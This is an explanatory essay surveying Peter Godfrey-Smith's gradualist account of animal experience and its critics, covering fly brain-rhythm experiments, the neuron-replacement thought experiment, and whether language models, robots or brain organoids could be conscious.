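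LeDoux's case rests on what people can do without awareness. In masking experiments, a second image follows the first so quickly that people say they never saw the first, though it still affects their responses. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, but guess better than chance about what is there. If the human brain can do this much unconsciously, a crab's brain might do everything that way. He also separates fear from the circuits that make an animal freeze or flee. A drug could quieten those circuits and leave an anxious patient feeling just as anxious, which is one reason he thinks the distinction matters in medicine.

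In his view, feeling requires the brain to represent its own mental states, and in humans this depends on the prefrontal cortex. A well-known difficulty for this theory arises if someone perceives a blue sky but represents themselves as perceiving a red one. If they experience blue, representing the perception seems to have no effect on the experience. If they experience red, our thoughts about our own perceptions would have to be as detailed as the colours we see, and they don't seem to be.

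LeDoux also treats verbal report as the best evidence of consciousness, which puts other animals at a disadvantage. Research can begin with reports without treating them as decisive, much as people judged heat by touch before they had thermometers. Researchers could look for abilities and brain activity that accompany reported experience in people, then test whether the same features occur together in other species.

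Godfrey-Smith himself answers that processes that stay in the background in humans may be felt in animals with simpler minds. That is possible, but he has little evidence for it. LeDoux is right to demand a way of separating conscious from unconscious processing, and the crab and bee experiments don't yet provide one. This is more a reason to be cautious about crabs than to conclude that they feel nothing.

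### Experience as a latecomer

Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends a related view that Godfrey-Smith calls the "latecomer" view. Lakhany was answering *Other Minds*, but most of his argument applies to *Metazoa* too. He starts from global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain shares it among many specialised processes for use in planning and decisions. He argues that simpler animals manage without such sharing, so crediting them with experience explains nothing about what they do.

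His most striking evidence comes from rats that had lost all of the brain above the midbrain. They struggled against a feeding tube, pushed at it with their forepaws and cried out. After an injection, they tried to bite the syringe and licked the spot where the needle had gone in. Lakhany doubts that such rats feel anything. If he is right, even behavior that looks like suffering can happen without it.

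He uses this against a zebrafish experiment that Godfrey-Smith had discussed. Fish injected with a chemical thought to cause pain moved to a part of the tank they normally liked less, where the water contained a painkiller. Lakhany suggests that an unconscious protective response could have kept them swimming until the signals from the injury faded. That might explain the fish's behaviour, but it explains the bumblebees' less well, because they used learned colours to weigh heat against sugar. It also isn't certain that the rats felt nothing, since that depends on which parts of the brain are necessary for experience.

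Lakhany also asks what experience does for an animal on Godfrey-Smith's account. A trait that evolved by natural selection should have given some advantage, and the global workspace provides one. Godfrey-Smith answers that experience has no separate function. Natural selection favoured animals that could act well, and he thinks experience is part of that activity. The answer is consistent, but it will satisfy only readers who already accept his materialism.

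The two do agree that evolving gradually doesn't mean evolving early. Lakhany points out that working memory, which the global workspace uses, comes in more and less developed forms. Experience could therefore have begun late and still developed gradually, so we can't infer from gradualism alone whether a slug feels anything.

### What evolution can tell us

In *How to Live in the Moment*, De Weerd and Dung (2025) question how much the past can reveal about consciousness. They mainly criticize Veit, who thinks consciousness evolved to help animals choose between competing needs. These choices became much harder in the Cambrian, and in his view feelings gave animals a common scale for comparing their needs.

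De Weerd and Dung reply that this shows at most why animals needed to evaluate their options, not why the evaluation had to be felt. It is just as easy to construct other evolutionary histories. For example, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has proposed that consciousness helps us understand our own minds and so predict what others will do, which would make self-awareness central. We can't use fossils to choose between these accounts unless we already know what consciousness does, and we learn that by studying living humans and animals.

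They don't think Godfrey-Smith makes this mistake. They describe him as placing features such as complex sensing on the evolutionary tree, then considering what those features might imply. Experience might grow along with them, begin only above some level of complexity, or require a special kind of processing that evolved late. The tree doesn't show which of these is correct.

De Weerd also criticised Veit in a separate article, and Veit says the criticism was meant to cover Godfrey-Smith too. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) calls it a straw man. He sees no reason why an evolutionary approach to consciousness should ignore human evidence, since biologists who study the evolution of the eye don't ignore human eyes. He adds that this evidence is less reliable for animals more distantly related to us, so anyone who bases a theory mainly on humans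 may mistake human peculiarities for requirements of all experience.

That is a good defence of using both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't explain why evaluation should be felt, which Veit leaves for another reply. The history of life supports the first premise of the gradualist argument in *Metazoa*, but the second premise, that experience is a physical activity, needs other support.

### Consideration without equal status

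Since crabs and bees may feel, Godfrey-Smith wants to extend moral consideration to many more animals, but he writes that this "is not the same as extension of rights". He says he isn't trying to make mosquitoes and aphids fellow citizens, or arguing that we must radically change how we behave towards them.

Herman calls this "half-measures". The book has placed humans in a large community of experiencing animals, so he thinks people who deny rights to the other animals now have to justify doing so. His objection is strongest where the evidence is good and the practice is harsh. One example is insect farming, which more people now recommend as a source of protein and which would involve enormous numbers of animals. But Herman moves too quickly from experience to equal standing. Someone can believe an aphid's interests count for something and still think a person's count for more.

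Godfrey-Smith quotes Carruthers, who wrote in 2007 that invertebrates make no direct claims on us and that it isn't wrong to ignore their suffering. By contrast, the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Godfrey-Smith signed in 2024, says there is "at least a realistic possibility" of experience in insects, decapod crustaceans and cephalopods, among others. It also says that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect these animals is irresponsible (both quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness must be adaptive*, 2024).

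The declaration deals with cases where an animal either feels or doesn't and we can't tell which. Strong gradualism raises a different problem, because it allows for true borderline cases. Many ethicists accept what Godfrey-Smith calls the Sentience Principle, that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration. If a lobster were a borderline case, the principle would give no definite answer about whether its interests count, and more research wouldn't produce one. It might be neither true nor false that we owe it to the lobster not to boil it alive. A gradualist could say that moral standing also comes in degrees, but Godfrey-Smith denies that experience has a single scale, so it isn't clear what would determine those degrees.

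## Brain rhythms and whether computers could be conscious

Half of Godfrey-Smith's account of experience is about sensing and acting from a point of view. The other half is about the electrical activity of nervous systems, and it gives him his main reason for doubting that computers feel anything.

*Metazoa* comes to this subject through fish. Herman recounts how the book moves from the lateral line to the sense that lets sharks detect electric fields. Living bodies produce weak electric fields, so a shark can find prey it can't see. Human brains produce them too. In 1929 Hans Berger, using the electroencephalogram (EEG) he had invented, described rhythmic electrical activity in the human brain, which he called alpha waves. Hanson (2021) notes in *Spontaneous electrical low-frequency oscillations* that neuroscientists then mostly ignored such activity for decades because they thought of the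 brain as a machine that responds to stimuli. Alpha waves don't fit that picture well, since they tend to start when people close their eyes.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of activity in a brain. In the first, a neuron fires and releases chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. These cell-to-cell signals form a network. The second kind is slower and more diffuse. Charged atoms move back and forth across the membranes of many cells, often too weakly to make any one cell fire, and the resulting rhythms, which he calls large-scale dynamic patterns, can span much of the brain.

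Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, says that brain rhythms are partly distinct from the firing of neurons, though each affects the other. He also warns that the physical basis of the rhythms is controversial.

### Uploading in *Metazoa*

According to *Minds of their own* (2020), Standpoint's review of *Metazoa*, Godfrey-Smith finds far-fetched some people's hope of surviving death by having a computer run a copy of their mind. He thinks that our subjectivity is based in specific biological processes, including patterns of electrical activity across large parts of the brain, and that it could not be transferred to any existing kind of computer. The reviewer considers the whole book his argument for this view.

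Andrews, in The Philosophers' Magazine, also reports that Godfrey-Smith dismisses uploading, but she takes the book to imply that only living things can be conscious. He has since taken a weaker position, saying in a 2023 talk that a conscious machine "might not have to be alive" and perhaps needn't be made of the same materials as an animal.

That talk, Godfrey-Smith's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), gives a much fuller argument than the one reviewers report from the book. He developed the argument in a 2024 paper and in the 2026 essay. He calls his view "neural dynamics of subjectivity" because it explains experience by combining a point of view with the way nervous systems work.

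### Replacing neurons with chips

Many materialists believe in substrate neutrality, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment that Zenon Pylyshyn may have been the first to propose and the philosopher David Chalmers developed in detail. In it, surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, while you go on chatting as usual. It would be odd if your experience faded while you carried on describing how vivid everything looked. But if it doesn't fade, a brain made entirely of chips can have experience.

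Godfrey-Smith thinks that "the same job" has no exact meaning. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two parallel processes might fall slightly out of step. Whether the chip still does the neuron's job depends on how finely we describe that job. Functional similarity is therefore a matter of degree, and a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware is impossible. As the surgeons put in more chips, small differences would build up in the brain and in behavior, for example in the timing of speech, so there would be no guarantee that experience stayed the same. He credits this argument to the philosopher Rosa Cao, who sat in on a course he taught at Harvard around 2006 and kept questioning whether hardware was irrelevant.

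The obvious answer is that differences this small don't matter. Our brains' timing presumably shifts a little whenever we are tired or have drunk coffee, and we don't stop feeling things. Chalmers has a more precise version. Biological processes are noisy, so a neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way every time, and a copy only has to be accurate to within that variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires between 8 and 12 milliseconds after a signal arrives. A chip that fires after 10 milliseconds is doing something the neuron could have done.

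Godfrey-Smith replies that the noise is part of how a living system works, so a chip that fired after exactly 10 milliseconds every time would differ from the neuron in that respect. Neurons also change as they are used, and these changes compound over time, so comparing one response with another would not reveal them.

His reply shows that there would be a difference, but not that it would affect experience. An engineer could also try to build chips that vary at random and change with use. Godfrey-Smith accepts the general point. He says his argument shows only that we don't have to believe in substrate neutrality, and that a computer of present-day design might still reproduce everything that matters.

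Ned Block, another philosopher who favors a biological view, rejects the thought experiment for a different reason. He argues that even if behavior stayed exactly the same, assuming that experience did too would beg the question. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees, but his own claim is that a brain and a computer do different things inside, however the computer is programmed. He doesn't claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they feel.

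### Rhythms and attention in flies

To show that such differences matter, Godfrey-Smith needs a feature of brains that computers lack and that is connected with experience. He proposes the brain's large-scale rhythms. In people, these rhythms differ between sleep and waking and between relaxation and concentration, and they change under anaesthesia.

Bees, flies and octopuses have brain rhythms similar to ours, so the rhythms are not peculiar to our kind of brain. These animals also sleep, pay attention to things and succumb to anaesthetics. Their brains evolved separately from ours and have very different layouts. *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* notes that an octopus or a bee has neither a cortex nor a thalamus, the relay station deep in the vertebrate brain. Godfrey-Smith infers that experience depends less on a brain's layout than on kinds of activity that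 these animals share.

His main examples come from research on fruit flies, whose brains have around 200,000 neurons. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan recorded electrical activity in flies' brains while a shape moved through the flies' field of view. They found a response at 20 to 30 cycles per second, which is in what neuroscientists call the beta range, and another, slower wave. Godfrey-Smith describes several differences between the two:

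- Reward changed the beta response but not the slower wave.
- The beta response was sensitive to the object's shape but not to whether it was lighter or darker than the background. The reverse was true of the slower wave.
- In a sleep-like state, the beta response became much weaker, while the slower wave did not.

The beta response therefore seems to reflect the fly's interest in an object, and not just the pattern of light reaching its eyes. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a 2022 review, gives the example of researchers who raised that interest by teaching flies to associate the object with the smell of banana, which made the response stronger.

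Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues in van Swinderen's laboratory published a more elaborate experiment in 2020. They showed flies a large object and a small one, which flickered at different rates. An object's flicker shows up in a fly's brain activity when the fly is attending to it, so the researchers could use the flicker to tell which object had the fly's attention. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and in the control condition their brain activity matched the large object's flicker more closely.

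The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that they would associate the small object with reward. When both objects were in view again, the flies were more likely to attend to the small one. Their beta rhythm also synchronised with the small object's flicker, even though the flicker was slower than the rhythm. According to a summary by the German research funder DFG, these 20-to-30-cycle rhythms increased when the flies paid attention, and synchronised with the object they attended to.

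Both experiments show that the rhythms and attention change together, but neither changed the rhythms directly to see whether attention would follow. In the 2020 experiment, the reward circuit could have redirected attention without acting through the rhythms, and the change in rhythm could have been a side effect. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, by Van De Poll and van Swinderen, describes the circuit as an arousal system, which could easily affect many things.

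It is also unclear whether a fly that attends to something feels anything. According to the 2022 review, the stronger response may indicate that the fly experienced the object, but further work has to rule out automatic sorting, in which the brain marks a stimulus as worth approaching or avoiding. This concern is another form of LeDoux's complaint about animal behavior.

### Are the rhythms a by-product?

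Many neuroscientists think that brain rhythms are a by-product of more important activity. Cells may oscillate simply because of how they are built, and oscillating things tend to synchronize, as pendulum clocks do. The rhythms might then speed up or slow down with other brain activity. Godfrey-Smith says that on this view they matter no more than the hum of an old computer. A less dismissive view is that they help keep the brain running smoothly but contribute nothing to thought or feeling.

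Godfrey-Smith answers that rhythms can coordinate neurons in widely separated areas so that they fire together. In the late twentieth century Rodolfo Llinás, Wolf Singer, Francis Crick and others proposed that fast rhythms bind the colours and shapes we see into whole objects. That idea is still very controversial. Godfrey-Smith has better evidence from a recent study, in which people did better at memory tasks after researchers used an electrical device on their scalps to make a slow rhythm more synchronised.

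Unlike the fly experiments, the memory study acted on the rhythm itself, which gives a reason to think that some rhythms are useful. But better memory isn't the same as a change in experience, and a rhythm could be useful to the brain in the way a steady blood supply is.

Block raised another difficulty. Electric lights and similar sources constantly expose us to flicker at various frequencies, and we might expect this to disturb our brain rhythms. If those rhythms mattered a lot to consciousness, we should surely notice. Godfrey-Smith replied only, "Good question." Part of an answer may be that most lamps flicker much faster than the rhythms he has in mind, while slower strobe lights can make people see colours and patterns that aren't there. But the strobe might produce these effects through ordinary firing in the visual system. The fly experiments make Block's question harder to dismiss,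 because they show that an outside flicker and a brain's own rhythm can synchronise.

The rhythms are also widespread. *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish, has at most a few thousand neurons and no brain, but slow waves pass through its nerve net. Hanson points out that these waves repeat every 10 to 100 seconds, as do waves in a human brain network that is most active at rest. She also cites evidence of slow electrical rhythms in plants, fungi and bacteria, and suggests that they help hold an organism together as a unit.

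If she is right, the rhythms have a function, but it may have nothing to do with feeling. Godfrey-Smith rules out plants and bacteria because they have no nervous systems. In his view, experience requires both rhythms and a network of cell-to-cell signals, in an animal with a point of view. This is consistent, but it means we can infer little about an organism's experience from its rhythms until we know what else it has.

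### Having a rhythm and representing one

Godfrey-Smith argues that a programmer couldn't give an AI system brain rhythms just by adding them to its program, because a program can represent a rhythm without the computer having one. A computer can calculate every swing of a pendulum while nothing inside it swings. It could likewise calculate a brain rhythm without any large-scale electrical pattern passing through its hardware.

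For some processes, this distinction makes no difference. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator, for example, really does add. Godfrey-Smith accepts something similar for the signals between neurons. He thinks a computer can do more than represent these signals, because they can have a kind of physical reality in its hardware.

Whether a computer could be conscious depends largely on what the rhythms contribute. If they matter only because they influence when neurons fire, a program that reproduced the timing might not need the rhythms themselves. If the physical activity spreading through the brain is part of what experience is, no program can supply it. Godfrey-Smith holds the second view, but the evidence on attention and memory fits either.

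He leaves open the possibility that machines could be conscious. Someone might build hardware in which diffuse electrical patterns arose alongside a signalling network and changed with what the machine sensed. The sizes and shapes of its parts would affect how the rhythms kept going, and the points in the network would need something like cell membranes. He knows of no such hardware today. In *Peter Godfrey-Smith on interfering with wild nature, accepting death*, an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called it very unlikely that people would replicate their minds in machines like these, though he said he shouldn't be confident about that. He was fairly confident only that discussions of uploading leave out much of what probably matters in brains.

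### Why a rhythm should feel like anything

Even if everything so far is right, someone can still ask why brain rhythms should be felt. Godfrey-Smith starts his answer with ordinary experience. Your mood, your energy, background sounds and the chair pressing against you all affect how a moment feels, even when you are attending to something else. He calls the total way things feel at a moment an "experiential profile". The brain has its own large-scale patterns of activity, and sights, sounds, touch and mood all alter them at once. He thinks this gives brain activity the right structure to explain experience, though he acknowledges that this part of his argument isn't based on experiments.

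If experience is brain activity of this kind, the likeness may explain why experience has so many sides, but it doesn't explain why such activity is felt at all. The weather also consists of large-scale patterns that many influences alter at once, and nobody thinks a storm has experiences. Godfrey-Smith would point out that a storm has no senses and no point of view, but this reply raises the earlier doubts about whether a point of view is enough for experience.

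In *The hatching of consciousness*, Birch (2021) makes a related objection to *Metazoa* itself. Philosophers were discussing the link between rhythms and consciousness in the early 1990s, when Chalmers asked why such rhythms should give rise to experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks this question is less pressing for brain-wide activity than for local activity, but Birch doesn't see why. He adds that the worm *C. elegans* has brain-wide patterns that help to regulate its behavior and its sleep-wake cycle, so anyone who doubts that the worm feels anything will not be persuaded that such patterns give rise to experience.

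Block has suggested a different biological feature, the constant switching between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith suspects that complex brains could hardly work any other way. A purely chemical brain would be slow, and a purely electrical one could not easily rewire itself through learning. He can see why evolution would favour the switching but not how it would help to explain feeling, and Birch could raise much the same objection to the rhythms.

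### Language models, robots and brain organoids

Godfrey-Smith thinks experience requires both brain-like rhythms and the kind of perspective that an animal gains from sensing and acting. Language models such as ChatGPT have neither. Robots with good senses come closer to having such a perspective, so for them the issue is the physical nature of their control systems. He thinks we have more reason for moral caution about many animals only distantly related to us than about present-day computers, whatever programs they run.

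AI systems have become far more capable since *Metazoa* appeared in 2020, and Godfrey-Smith describes the language models that have emerged since about 2022 as "disturbingly impressive". This progress doesn't by itself count against his view, because he allows that a computer may be genuinely intelligent and still feel nothing. He thinks a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to thinking but a large difference to feeling. He therefore can't tell from a machine's performance alone whether it feels anything, and would need to know what was happening physically inside it.

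Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different routes. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of the view that the biology of living systems matters to consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in his book-length survey of the debate, *AI and Consciousness* (2026), lists Seth, Block and Godfrey-Smith among prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. He also reports that many leading experts give a substantial probability to conscious AI in the near term. He finds it implausible that either group is overlooking a simple argument that would show it to be obviously wrong. Godfrey-Smith's case fits this assessment, since it depends on a conjecture about rhythms that he calls speculative.

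His view is more permissive about brain organoids, small clumps of living brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. Godfrey-Smith's notes to *Living on Earth* cite a 2021 study by Ranmal Samarasinghe and colleagues that found neural oscillations in human organoids. He thinks organoids, and hybrids of electronics with enough living tissue, may pose practical problems quite soon. An organoid in a dish is almost the reverse of a robot with good senses, because it has the right kind of material but little to sense and no body to move. If experience needs both a point of view and brain rhythms, an organoid without a body may feel nothing, but connecting it to sensors and a robotic arm would remove part of the reason for thinking so.
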